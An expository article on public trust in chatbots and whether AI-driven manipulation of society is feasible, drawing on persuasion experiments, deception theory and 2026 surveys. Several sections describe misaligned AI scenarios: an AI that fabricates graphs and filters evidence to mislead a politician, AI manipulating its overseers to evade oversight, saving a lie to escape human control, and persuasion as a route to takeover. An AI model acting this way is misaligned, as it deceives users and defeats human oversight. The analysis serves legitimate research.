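# Public trust in AI as a source of truth and the feasibility of AI-driven manipulation of society

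## Trust, reliance, persuasion and manipulation

Public trust in AI as a source of truth is the extent to which people believe, and act on, what chatbots and AI-written search summaries tell them. Researchers study it with surveys, experiments and records of how people use chatbots. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (OpenAI, 2026, *DevDay 2026 Recap*), and Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Many of these people are looking things up, since OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT's search-like queries come to about a fifth of Google's volume (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*).

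Many commentators infer that because people treat AI as a source of truth, whoever controls AI could manipulate society. The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2026), introducing an interview on propaganda, described chatbots as a propaganda tool with a reach beyond anything Joseph Goebbels had. beSpacific's excerpt from The Atlantic, *the information war will be fought through chatbots*, warns that the people who control AI products, including Elon Musk, can now shape how news of an event reaches the public, no matter which journalists the chatbot cites.

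In May 2025, Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) open their report of a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with this episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer the beliefs of millions by changing a chatbot's instructions. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) grants that AI systems persuade people well in experiments, but thinks that getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

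### The steps of the inference

The inference sounds like a single step. It needs at least six things to be true:

1. People use AI systems to find things out.
2. They believe the answers.
3. They still believe them when the question is contested or a mistake would be costly.
4. The manipulator's message reaches them.
5. They act on it, for instance by voting or by refusing a treatment.
6. Enough of them do so to change something for the whole society.

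User numbers show only how many people use chatbots. Surveys of trust in chatbots give some evidence of whether people believe what chatbots tell them, but not of whether a manipulator's message would reach them.

Since John Zaller's 1992 account of public opinion, political scientists have used a shorter version of this chain, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply it to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They criticize earlier research because nearly all of it measured only acceptance, among people to whom the researchers had shown the message.

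The omission matters because the steps multiply. In a hypothetical country of 100 million voters, half use chatbots. If one in ten of those users sees a message favouring a ballot proposal, it reaches 5 million people. If it changes the minds of 4% of them, or 200,000 people, and half of those vote accordingly, 100,000 votes change, which is 0.1% of the electorate. Doubling either the message's reach or its persuasiveness doubles the result, and if either is zero, no votes change.

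The 100,000 votes would decide a very close referendum, but persuading that many people falls far short of making most of a country believe something false. The multiplication is also only a rough guide, because the steps affect one another. Velez and colleagues point out that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. The effect could also be larger than the multiplication suggests, because a person who accepts a claim may repeat it to friends who never used the chatbot.

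### What the terms mean

A woman might ask a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood pressure tablets. A week later, she might ask it about a proposal on her city's ballot to raise the sales tax to fund buses.

**Stated trust** is how much people say they believe an AI system's output when surveyed. If the woman tells a pollster that she doesn't much trust medical information from chatbots, her stated trust is low.

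**Reliance** is acting on an AI system's answer or adopting it, whatever one says about trusting it. A woman who tells a pollster that she distrusts chatbots still relies on one if she takes a painkiller because it said the drug was safe with her other tablets. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. It notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as she might if the pharmacy were shut. If the chatbot's answer was wrong, she has shown **overreliance**, the adoption of a wrong AI answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also treats overreliance as an action and describes its relationship to trust as non-linear, so the two need not rise in proportion. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier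 studies found that a person's general propensity to trust did not predict how far they relied on AI assistance.

Researchers therefore measure reliance directly, usually in two rounds. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the AI's answer. Counting how often people agree with the AI would overstate reliance, because some of them would have given the same answer without it.

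A high switch rate is not a problem if the AI is usually right. **Calibration** is the match between how far people rely on a source and how often it is right, but people can be calibrated without knowing which answers are wrong. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 medical questions right, someone who always follows it ends up with 10 wrong answers. Someone who follows it 90 times and rejects 10 answers at random is perfectly calibrated, but on average still follows 9 wrong answers and rejects 9 right ones. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis favour a stricter standard, "appropriate reliance", which requires people to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and accept or reject them accordingly.

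**Taking an answer at face value** means accepting it without checking, usually on a question where one had no firm view. The woman has never heard of the bus proposal, so she has no objections for the chatbot to overcome. She asks what the proposal would do, reads that it would cost a typical household little and shorten many journeys, and is mildly in favour from then on.

**Persuasion** is using a message to change a view or an action that a person already had. If she had been planning to vote no and the chatbot's arguments had changed her vote to yes, it would have persuaded her. The persuasion is overt if the chatbot openly argues for the tax in a conversation about it. It is stealth persuasion if she asks for help with her household budget and the chatbot, on somebody's instructions, includes an undisclosed argument for the tax in its reply.

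Much of the dispute over AI and public opinion depends on the difference between accepting an answer at face value and being open to persuasion. Simon's claim that views are hard to shift is about people who already have them. Velez and colleagues likewise had their chatbot argue against the position each participant already held, except for neutral participants, for whom they chose a side at random. Weak effects in such a test do not rule out larger ones among people with no opinion. Conversely, a person who accepts a chatbot's answer about painkillers may be impossible to persuade about immigration.

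**Manipulation** is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. If the chatbot invents a figure for how much time bus passengers would save, and the woman votes yes because of it, the chatbot has manipulated her, whether or not she already had a view. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) both class manipulation as a kind of persuasion, because they use "persuasion" more broadly, without requiring an existing view. Both contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine.

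The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is unclear. A chatbot could tell the woman only accurate facts and omit any that count against the tax. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case with no bright line, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The same problem arises in experiments. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and actions "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have responded to honest arguments, manipulative ones or both. They also count manipulation as a harm in itself because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide, even if it changes nothing or leads to a choice that suits her.

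Language models also make ordinary mistakes, which are false statements that serve nobody's purpose. The wrong answer about the painkiller may well be one of them. Ordinary definitions of deception are hard to apply here because they require an intention to deceive, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by using the term "strategic deception" for false output that depends on instructions or rewards. The practical test is whether the system would give the true answer under different instructions.

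### Three senses of "high stakes"

Akbulut and colleagues label the domains of public policy, finance and health "high-stakes", but an error harms different people in each. A wrong answer about the painkiller could hurt the woman badly but would hurt almost nobody else. A wrong answer about the bus tax does her very little harm, because her vote will hardly ever decide the result, but the same error among many thousands of voters could do the city a great deal of harm. She therefore has less reason to check the answer about the bus tax, even though it matters more to other people.

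People also call a subject high-stakes because they feel strongly about it. Strong feelings indicate how hard it will be to change a person's existing view, but not how serious the consequences of an error would be.

| Question | Cost of an error to the person | Cost to society | Usual strength of prior view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take this painkiller with my tablets? | High | Low | Weak |
| Should the city raise its sales tax to pay for buses? | Low | High | Weak |
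| Should abortion be legal? | Varies widely | High | Strong |
| Which football club is the greatest? | None | None | Strong |

The entries for harm to society apply only if errors are isolated. If one chatbot gave a million patients the same wrong answer to the painkiller question, the error would become a public-health problem.

Universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, shows that a policy can have large consequences even when few people have fixed opinions about it. The survey by Velez and colleagues described a payment of $1,500 a month, which would cost the United States trillions of dollars a year if every adult received it. They chose the subject because few Americans had fixed opinions about it, and they would expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. They measured the strength of a prior view by its distance from the middle of the answer scale.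 This measure is usable but crude, since people can tick "strongly agree" on a matter they have thought about for only a minute.

### Who might do the manipulating

Most people picture the manipulator as the company that runs the chatbot. The company writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), controls the training, and already has an audience. But it would have to bring up the chosen subject often enough without users noticing and leaving. It might also sell its influence. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility of chatbots funded by advertising, with their biases sold to the highest bidder.

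An outsider can try to influence the same chatbot's answers by planting stories online. In the Miami Herald, the columnist Andres Oppenheimer quotes an analyst who says that Russia and Iran have created hundreds of websites posing as local news outlets, and that web-searching chatbots increasingly draw on them. The outsider needs no access to the chatbot's company, but cannot choose the wording of the answer or be sure that the chatbot will use the planted story.

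A political campaign can deploy its own chatbot and script it completely, but it lacks people to talk to. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for conventional methods. However, they also judged conventional methods much easier to scale up. Opposing campaigns can buy the same tools, and their efforts may cancel out, which is one of the reasons Jones and Bergen give for thinking that the net effect could be negligible. That reason applies less to a company whose chatbot has no serious rival among its users.

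The remaining candidate is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jones and Bergen distinguish this danger from misuse, in which a person has the bad intention. A misaligned system would have the same access to users as the company, but would use it without the company's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers manipulation as a way AI systems could evade oversight. To do that, a system might need to manipulate only its few overseers, rather than a whole society.

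A result about one of these manipulators does not necessarily apply to the others. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues simulates a company that changes its model's system prompt but not its training.

### How researchers measure an effect

People who choose to ask a chatbot about the bus tax may differ from those who do not, for example because they already like buses. Researchers remove such differences through **random assignment**, which means letting chance decide who gets which treatment. In such an experiment, 500 people might talk to a chatbot that argues for the tax while another 500 talk to one about the weather. If 46% of the first group then support the tax, against 40% of the second, the conversation about the tax probably caused the gap.

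That gap is six **percentage points**, the difference between two percentages. Relative to 40%, it is a rise of 15%, which sounds larger. Percentage points here measure the share of people on one side of a line, so they are not the same as points on an attitude scale. If everybody moves from 30 to 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rises by 10 points, but nobody crosses the midpoint and a vote might come out the same.

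Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers often convert their results into **standard deviations**, a measure of the typical spread of views in a sample. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.14 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, or 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. When they treated the $1,500 payment as a hypothetical ballot proposal and counted neutral answers as votes against, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The same shift in average views can produce different changes in votes, depending on how many people were already close to the line between voting for and against.

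The **intention-to-treat effect** is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. Suppose researchers give 500 people a chatbot with secret instructions to favour the bus tax, but buses come up in only 200 people's conversations. If the message persuades 10% of those 200, the tax gains 20 supporters out of 500, an intention-to-treat effect of 4 percentage points. Dividing 4 by 0.4, the share of people reached, gives the 10-point effect among those who received the message. This calculation assumes that being assigned the chatbot influenced people only through the message.

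Velez and colleagues report that eight weeks of stealth persuasion had an intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about zero to 0.069. Assignment to the stealth chatbot raised the share of people who met at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that increase gives an estimate of 0.068 standard deviations among people who met an argument because of their assignment. The smaller estimate is more relevant to how a secret instruction would affect a company's whole user base, while the larger is a better guide to the strength of the message itself. Even the larger estimate is less than a fifth of the effect of the single open conversation.

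## Theories of when a trusted source can deceive

How easily someone who controls a trusted chatbot can deceive its users depends on how much the users check its claims and what prompts them to check. Psychologists and economists developed theories of such checking for human speakers. Writers on AI risk have since used the same ideas, sometimes to argue that people are easy to deceive and sometimes that they are hard to deceive.

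### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that, as human communication evolved, people also evolved mental habits for sorting good information from bad, which it calls epistemic vigilance. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect on them and do best to say whatever produces it, true or false. Without any defence against this, listeners could lose more by listening than they gained. Since people listen to one another all the time, the paper infers that they sort information well enough to benefit on average.

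Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without fear, but they also track where everybody is heading, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone lurches towards them.

Listeners check both the content of a claim and its source. A reliable source has to be competent, which means having the right information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Even three-year-olds prefer competent, benevolent informants and take past accuracy into account. Ideally, a listener would judge each source separately for each topic. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom a listener can trust about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. But these distinctions take effort, so people often settle for a general impression of trustworthiness.

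A chatbot gives its users plenty of evidence that it is competent but very little that it is benevolent. They can see whether its recipe works or its directions get them to the station, but they can't see the system prompt. If the company has secretly told the chatbot to favour a policy such as a bus tax, it is acting like a dealer who sells a print without mentioning that she owns it.

Vigilance also takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to make very little of it for claims that don't affect them. Someone who hears a radio report about a sport they don't follow has no reason to wonder whether it is true. Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the paper, took the argument further in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, where he argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds. If people check claims most carefully when an error would harm them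 most, they should be hardest to influence when the stakes are highest.

That is reassuring about the painkiller but much less so about the bus tax, where an error would do the voter herself almost no harm. If she already had a firm view, a claim that contradicted it would seem implausible to her and she would resist it. Without one, she has no strong motive to check the claim and no belief that it contradicts. So the theory predicts weak resistance on public questions that people have thought little about, including many that would interest someone trying to manipulate society.

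The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned whether listeners' vigilance explains why communication is reliable. Sperber (2013) replies in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because listeners would catch them if they weren't. If he is right, a company whose users stopped checking its chatbot would have one less reason to keep it honest.

### Truth-default theory

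The main rival account is communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. According to Levine (2014), people presume that others are honest, usually without considering the possibility of deceit. If they do consider it but find too little evidence, they may return to believing.

Levine regards this as a sensible way to live, because most communication is honest. A listener's overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy on true statements and on lies, weighted by how common each is. If 5% of what people hear is lies, someone who believes everything is right 95% of the time, though they fall for every lie. A suspicious person who catches 40% of the lies but accepts only 75% of the true statements is right 73% of the time.

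Levine's account also implies that deception has to be rare to be effective. A chatbot that lied about everything would soon lose its users' trust. But if it were accurate about medicines, recipes and tax forms, and misleading only about one ballot proposal, users' default assumption of honesty would leave them unprotected.

Levine cites experiments in which David Clare showed people true and false statements and asked some of them to list their thoughts. Fewer than 5% of those he had not first asked about honesty mentioned it. Older support comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who had participants learn invented statements about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people first believe a statement and need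 extra effort to doubt it.

Sperber and colleagues object that participants can infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice a reason for doubt unless they were already watching for one.

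Truth-default theory answers the last question with a list of triggers that can end the default:

- an apparent motive to lie
- a dishonest manner
- a story that contradicts itself
- a clash with something the listener knows
- a warning from somebody else

A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious. Judging that the speaker has lied takes more evidence still, and without it the suspicion fades.

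Most of these triggers would seldom occur in a conversation with a chatbot. Its manner is the same whether the answer is true or false. Its answers are usually coherent, and people tend to ask it about things they don't already know. A user who asks about buses has no obvious reason to think that the company cares about buses. The remaining trigger is a warning, for example from journalists who have found the secret instruction. Levine notes that people outside the laboratory mostly discover lies well after the event, through a confession or outside evidence, so users might not learn of the deception until after the referendum.

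People may keep believing a source even after a trigger gives them reason to doubt it. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, a 2020 experiment, asked people to judge statements about sexual harassment and told some of them why the speaker might lie. This reduced belief, as Levine would expect, except in the highest-quality statement. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary of his own research, Levine adds that his participants still believed most of what they heard even when he had made them highly suspicious. If both findings carry over to chatbots, a warning would reduce the effect of a well-written falsehood without removing it.

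Some evidence from the internet counts against the theory that people believe by default. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) with more than 190,000 participants, which found that people online more often rejected true information than accepted false information. But asking people whether a headline is true prompts them to consider that it might be false, and Levine predicts that they will believe more when nobody asks. People who use a chatbot to plan dinner are not asked whether its answers are true.

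More distrust would not necessarily help either. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes large replication studies in which trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no worse at telling lies from truths. Distrustful people accepted fewer lies but rejected more truths.

### Sobel's hostile adviser

Both theories treat a good record as a reason to trust. *A Theory of Credibility*, by the economist Joel Sobel (1985), examines how a dishonest adviser could exploit this. In its models, a person must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and can be judged only by what the adviser does. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser does this to build up trust, then lies when enough is at stake.

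Suppose a listener will ask an adviser four small questions and then a large one, and can check each answer before asking the next. She begins with a 0.5 chance that the adviser is honest, and an honest adviser always tells the truth. Let *q* be the chance, in her estimation, that a hostile adviser tells the truth on a small question. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, after *n* true answers the chance that the adviser is honest is

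0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × *q*ⁿ)

If she expects a hostile adviser to lie half the time, *q* is 0.5. Such an adviser has a 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, chance of giving four true answers, so after four true answers her estimate rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0625), about 0.94. If she expects a hostile adviser to tell the truth on every small matter, *q* is 1. True answers are then equally likely from either kind of adviser, so her estimate stays at 0.5.

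| True answers so far | Hostile adviser lies half the time | Hostile adviser lies one time in five | Hostile adviser saves the lie for the large question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The middle column describes a listener who correctly believes that hostile advisers lie on one question in five but hasn't considered when they lie. She ends up only 71% sure that the adviser is honest, which seems cautious. But she thinks even a hostile adviser would probably tell the truth on the fifth question, so she gives the fifth answer a 94% chance of being true. If half of all advisers are hostile and all of those lie on the large fifth question, the real chance is 50%.

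*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) bases a general theory of deception on the mistakes people make when they know their opponent's strategy only coarsely. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested the theory in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, using a game of twenty rounds, one of which counted for more than the others. Receivers faced either a human sender who profited from their mistakes or a machine that always told the truth, and they learned after each round whether the sender had lied. In the published version (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), about 25% of the time hostile senders told the truth until the key round and then lied. This tactic earned more than the others observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious at the key round. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. These people were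 playing a game about deception, so users who aren't thinking about deception might well be less careful.

Foresight doesn't fully protect the listener either. If she had begun by giving the adviser a 0.9 chance of being honest, foreseeing the tactic would leave her estimate at 0.9. She would reasonably follow the advice on the large question, and one time in ten it would harm her. The four true answers are evidence that the adviser knows the subject, but not of its motives. She needs other evidence to judge those, such as an audit of the chatbot's instructions.

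Whether a hostile adviser gains by saving its lie for a large question depends on how much it loses by answering the small ones truthfully. Suppose it loses 1 point for each true answer to a small question and gains 1 point for a believed lie on one, and any lie ends the relationship. If four small questions come before the large one, waiting loses 4 points, so it is better than lying at once only if the large lie is worth more than 5. A chatbot company can wait more easily because customers pay for true answers. It also has more to lose, since exposure could cost it a very valuable business, and for most companies few lies would be worth that. A misaligned AI that expected a single successful deception to free it from human control would calculate differently, because it would have no later business to protect.

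### Advisers that also filter the evidence

In Sobel's model, the listener can eventually find out that the adviser lied. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI adviser that also controls much of what the listener would use to find out.

The post assumes AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. One of them tries to convince a politician of the false claim that a longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI has given the politician excellent advice for months, and he once suffered badly for ignoring it. Now it raises concerns about the adviser. The politician's chief of staff, who uses the same AI, has noticed the adviser's absences. A think tank has published unflattering graphs that the AI made up. When the politician asks for the case against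 the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

The politician in this story believes the AI because believing it has served him well, not because of its salesmanship, and that reason applies to any claim it makes. According to the post, people who check everything will work more slowly than rivals who don't, so competition will push them towards trust. To mislead people, the AI needs only claims that are surprising but possible; the post doesn't suggest it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. It may not even need to lie, since it could show the politician true evidence for one side and leave out the rest.

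Filtering misleads people by making one source look like many. Suppose the politician initially gives the accusation a 10% chance, and each supporting report is twice as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. Six independent reports would raise the chance to 88%. If all six repeat a single report, they should raise it to only 18%. If the AI would have produced them whether or not the accusation was true, the chance should stay at 10%. A politician who doesn't know where the reports came from can't tell which figure is right. Some human groups shield their members from correction in a similar way. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes one that turned dissenters away and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend its officially public meetings.

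The LessWrong post answers three objections. The first is that governments adopt technology slowly, but the post notes that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people resist unwelcome beliefs. The post replies that an AI that knows its user well can present most claims in a way that suits him. The third is that somebody will expose the lie. The post argues that this is unreliable, given how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe, and that the AI may never show the politician the correction. A rival AI could expose the lie, but only if its goals led it to and somebody had put it in a position to do so.

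The post states that these answers depend on pessimistic assumptions: developers cannot reliably train the AI to do what they want, different AIs may collude, and nobody has taken precautions. It suggests precautions such as setting AIs with conflicting goals to check one another and preventing copies of one AI from sharing a large memory across a government. In Sobel's terms, these precautions would restore the listener's ability to discover a lie.

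### The comparison with biased human advisers

One commenter on the post replied that governments already live with advisers of this kind. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This causes problems, but it hasn't destroyed any democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to be much the same unless they became superhuman at persuasion or decision-making, or events became so bewildering that leaders had to defer to AI on nearly everything. The commenter also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that human advisers could not.

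The post's author answered that human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision-makers, and they still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI could advise many decision-makers at once and summarise the documents and conversations they relied on. The author thought that many smaller decisions, such as dismissing a trustworthy adviser, could add up to a catastrophe, and had no single catastrophic belief in mind.

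The commenter accepted that the temptation to defer to systems as capable as those the author had in mind would probably be large, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. That seems right. An experiment in which an AI argues with people measures how well it persuades, but the politician in the story never argues with his AI, so the result would be weak evidence of how much danger he is in.

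The comparison with human advisers is strongest when leaders can get a second opinion from someone who doesn't depend on the same AI. It is weaker for the public, because the largest chatbots now talk privately with a billion people a week, which no technical adviser has ever done.

### Persuasion as a route to AI takeover

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020, raised this worry before ChatGPT existed. It discusses news feeds, as well as chatbots that companies optimise to keep people engaged and could then retrain to promote an ideology. Kokotajlo considered selective reporting a much bigger problem than fake news. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, with a modest decline in society's ability to reason together. He thought even this decline would matter, because a society that reasons badly is worse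 at noticing and solving its other problems, including AI safety. If some ideologies got better tools than others, he expected the world to end up with fewer, stronger ideologies. He gave a 5% chance that the issue was more important than AI alignment.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) takes seriously the evolutionary argument that, because our ancestors gained both by manipulating others and by avoiding manipulation themselves, there should be no easy trick by which a stranger can change a person's important decisions in a short conversation. Political evidence also suggests that people are hard to persuade. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the propaganda studies that Barnes found estimated effects of one or two percentage points of the vote.

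But a chatbot can be familiar to its user and talk with them at length. Barnes argues that the shortage of time for personal conversation limits persuasion today, and that a companion or assistant could affect people's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse. In one scenario, an assistant is so reliably right about everyday matters the user can check that the user also trusts it on matters they can't check, and lets it summarise the news. The assistant would then be in the same position as Sobel's adviser, even if nobody had planned it. Developers who train an assistant on customer approval may get one that tells people what they want to hear. Barnes estimated a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible well before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called the number "very made-up", and judged the whole threat about ten times smaller than that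 of alignment failure.

The most recent statement of the case, Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (published by the research organisation Forethought, 7 December 2026), ranks persuasion higher, as one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean something like a better politician than Bill Clinton, not hypnosis. The paper argues that AI systems already persuade within the human range, that they could soon exceed the best humans, and that this ability would help them in many of the most likely routes to takeover. An AI that can't yet act on its own might persuade people to act for it. Even without a takeover, false beliefs could lead people to handle the arrival of superhuman AI badly.

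Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include lying, selective use of true facts, building relationships and changing what people pay attention to. That makes the argument harder to test, since evidence about one of these abilities may not apply to the others. An earlier Forethought article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, says that little is known about how persuasive AI currently is. Linch puts AI between professional and peak human level in laboratory conversations, but only between the median person and the professional in real life. One reason for the lower real-life estimate is that people who persuade for a living have taken up AI no faster than other office workers, whereas programmers, whose AI tools clearly work, have taken it up very fast. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and finds no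 evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. Linch has also become less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do AI research by itself.

A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that AI should surpass people in mathematics long before it does so in persuasion, because humans evolved to persuade one another but not to do mathematics. The commenter is unsure, however, because language models already argue rather well.

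*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) suggests a way around the evolved defences. The easiest way to persuade people to act is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. An AI that was very good at finding actions that benefited both the user and itself could get a great deal done without deceiving anyone. Vigilance would not stop it, because people who checked its claims would find them true. This is persuasion without manipulation as defined earlier, although many such bargains together might produce a result that nobody would have chosen.

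### The case that AI disinformation is overrated

Other writers think that fears about AI and public opinion repeat an earlier panic about fake news. They argue that most people see little false news online, and that the few who see a lot usually sought it out because it fit what they already believed. Changing minds is difficult, and the changes tend to fade. Publishers of falsehoods also compete for attention with established media, which have a strong incentive to expose a rival's errors. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier add that the audience for anti-establishment stories already has as many as it wants, so a larger supply would change little. Governments and large companies will also have better AI tools than fringe propagandists.

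These points are strong reasons to doubt that an outsider could manipulate society by flooding the internet with AI-written falsehoods. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that the owner of a popular chatbot could do so, because the owner already has the audience's attention, and a private answer on somebody's phone is harder for a rival to expose than a published story. The last of these points may even be a reason for concern, because if governments and large companies have the best tools, the danger lies in what they might want people to believe, as some sceptics of AI disinformation say themselves.

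The sceptics' claim that persuasion is hard survives this change of manipulator, but only for views that people already hold.

### Predictions that experiments could check

A researcher could test vigilance against truth-default theory by giving people wrong AI answers and varying how much a mistake would harm them or others. If Sperber and colleagues are right, people should adopt fewer wrong answers as the harm to themselves rises, while harm only to others should make less difference. Truth-default theory gives no reason to expect much change unless something also makes people suspect deceit.

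The result would need careful interpretation because truth-default theory is about honesty rather than accuracy. A person may double-check a chatbot's answer about medicines because it could be mistaken, without suspecting its motives. An experiment would need to tell some participants that the AI might be wrong and others that someone might have an interest in misleading them. The second warning should reduce belief under either theory, so that effect would not show which theory is correct. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, met the same difficulty when they compared truth-default theory with a third account, in which people weigh the information they have. The two accounts describe very different mental processes but make many of the same predictions about behaviour.

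An experiment based on Sobel's model could give one group several correct answers before a wrong one on a larger matter, and another group only the wrong answer. Listeners who foresee the tactic should gain no confidence in the adviser's motives from its record. Coarse reasoners should gain a lot, and should follow the wrong answer more often. If the earlier answers were on an unrelated subject, such as recipes before a question about taxes, a rise in trust would suggest that listeners had formed a general impression of the source, since skill with recipes is poor evidence of skill with taxes.

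Researchers could isolate the effect of filtering by letting everyone check the AI's claims, but giving half of them an independent search engine and the other half a search tool that the same AI controls. If the LessWrong argument is right, checking will protect the first group much more than the second, and the second group will feel just as well informed. The comparison with human advisers suggests a second experiment, in which people consult two AIs with opposite biases. If democracies cope with biased experts by hearing several of them, these people should make better decisions than people who consult only one AI.

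## Surveys of how far people say they trust AI

In 2026, two research organisations ran large surveys that asked people how far they trust AI. The Pew Research Center in Washington surveyed more than 5,000 American adults in February and again in August. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford surveyed people in 48 countries and territories early in the year and in nine countries in late summer. Their figures for trust in AI answers range from 6% to 76%, largely because they asked different people about different things.

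### The four surveys

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted on 17–23 February. Pew recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses, so nearly every American adult has a chance of taking part. About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, and 13% used them for news. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, 49% used chatbots at all, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between.

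The August survey (5,166 adults, 24–30 August) covered the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Of those who had seen them, 58% had at least some trust in the information, up from 53%, according to the news digest Plainspoke (2026). The 58% includes people with only some trust. In the 2025 survey, only 6% trusted the summaries a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*.

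The largest of the four is the Reuters Institute's annual news survey, which Egan, Robertson and colleagues (2026) present in *Digital News Report 2026*. The polling company YouGov questioned 97,520 people online between mid-January and the end of February. Respondents rated how far they agreed that they could "trust news in answers from AI chatbots most of the time". YouGov filled quotas for age, gender and region rather than sampling at random, so the survey has no ordinary margin of error, and Egan and colleagues advise readers to ignore differences of two percentage points or less.

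The nine-country study, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September, again using quotas, according to an online summary, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by one of the study's three authors, gives its main results on trust.

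| Source | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share who trust it |
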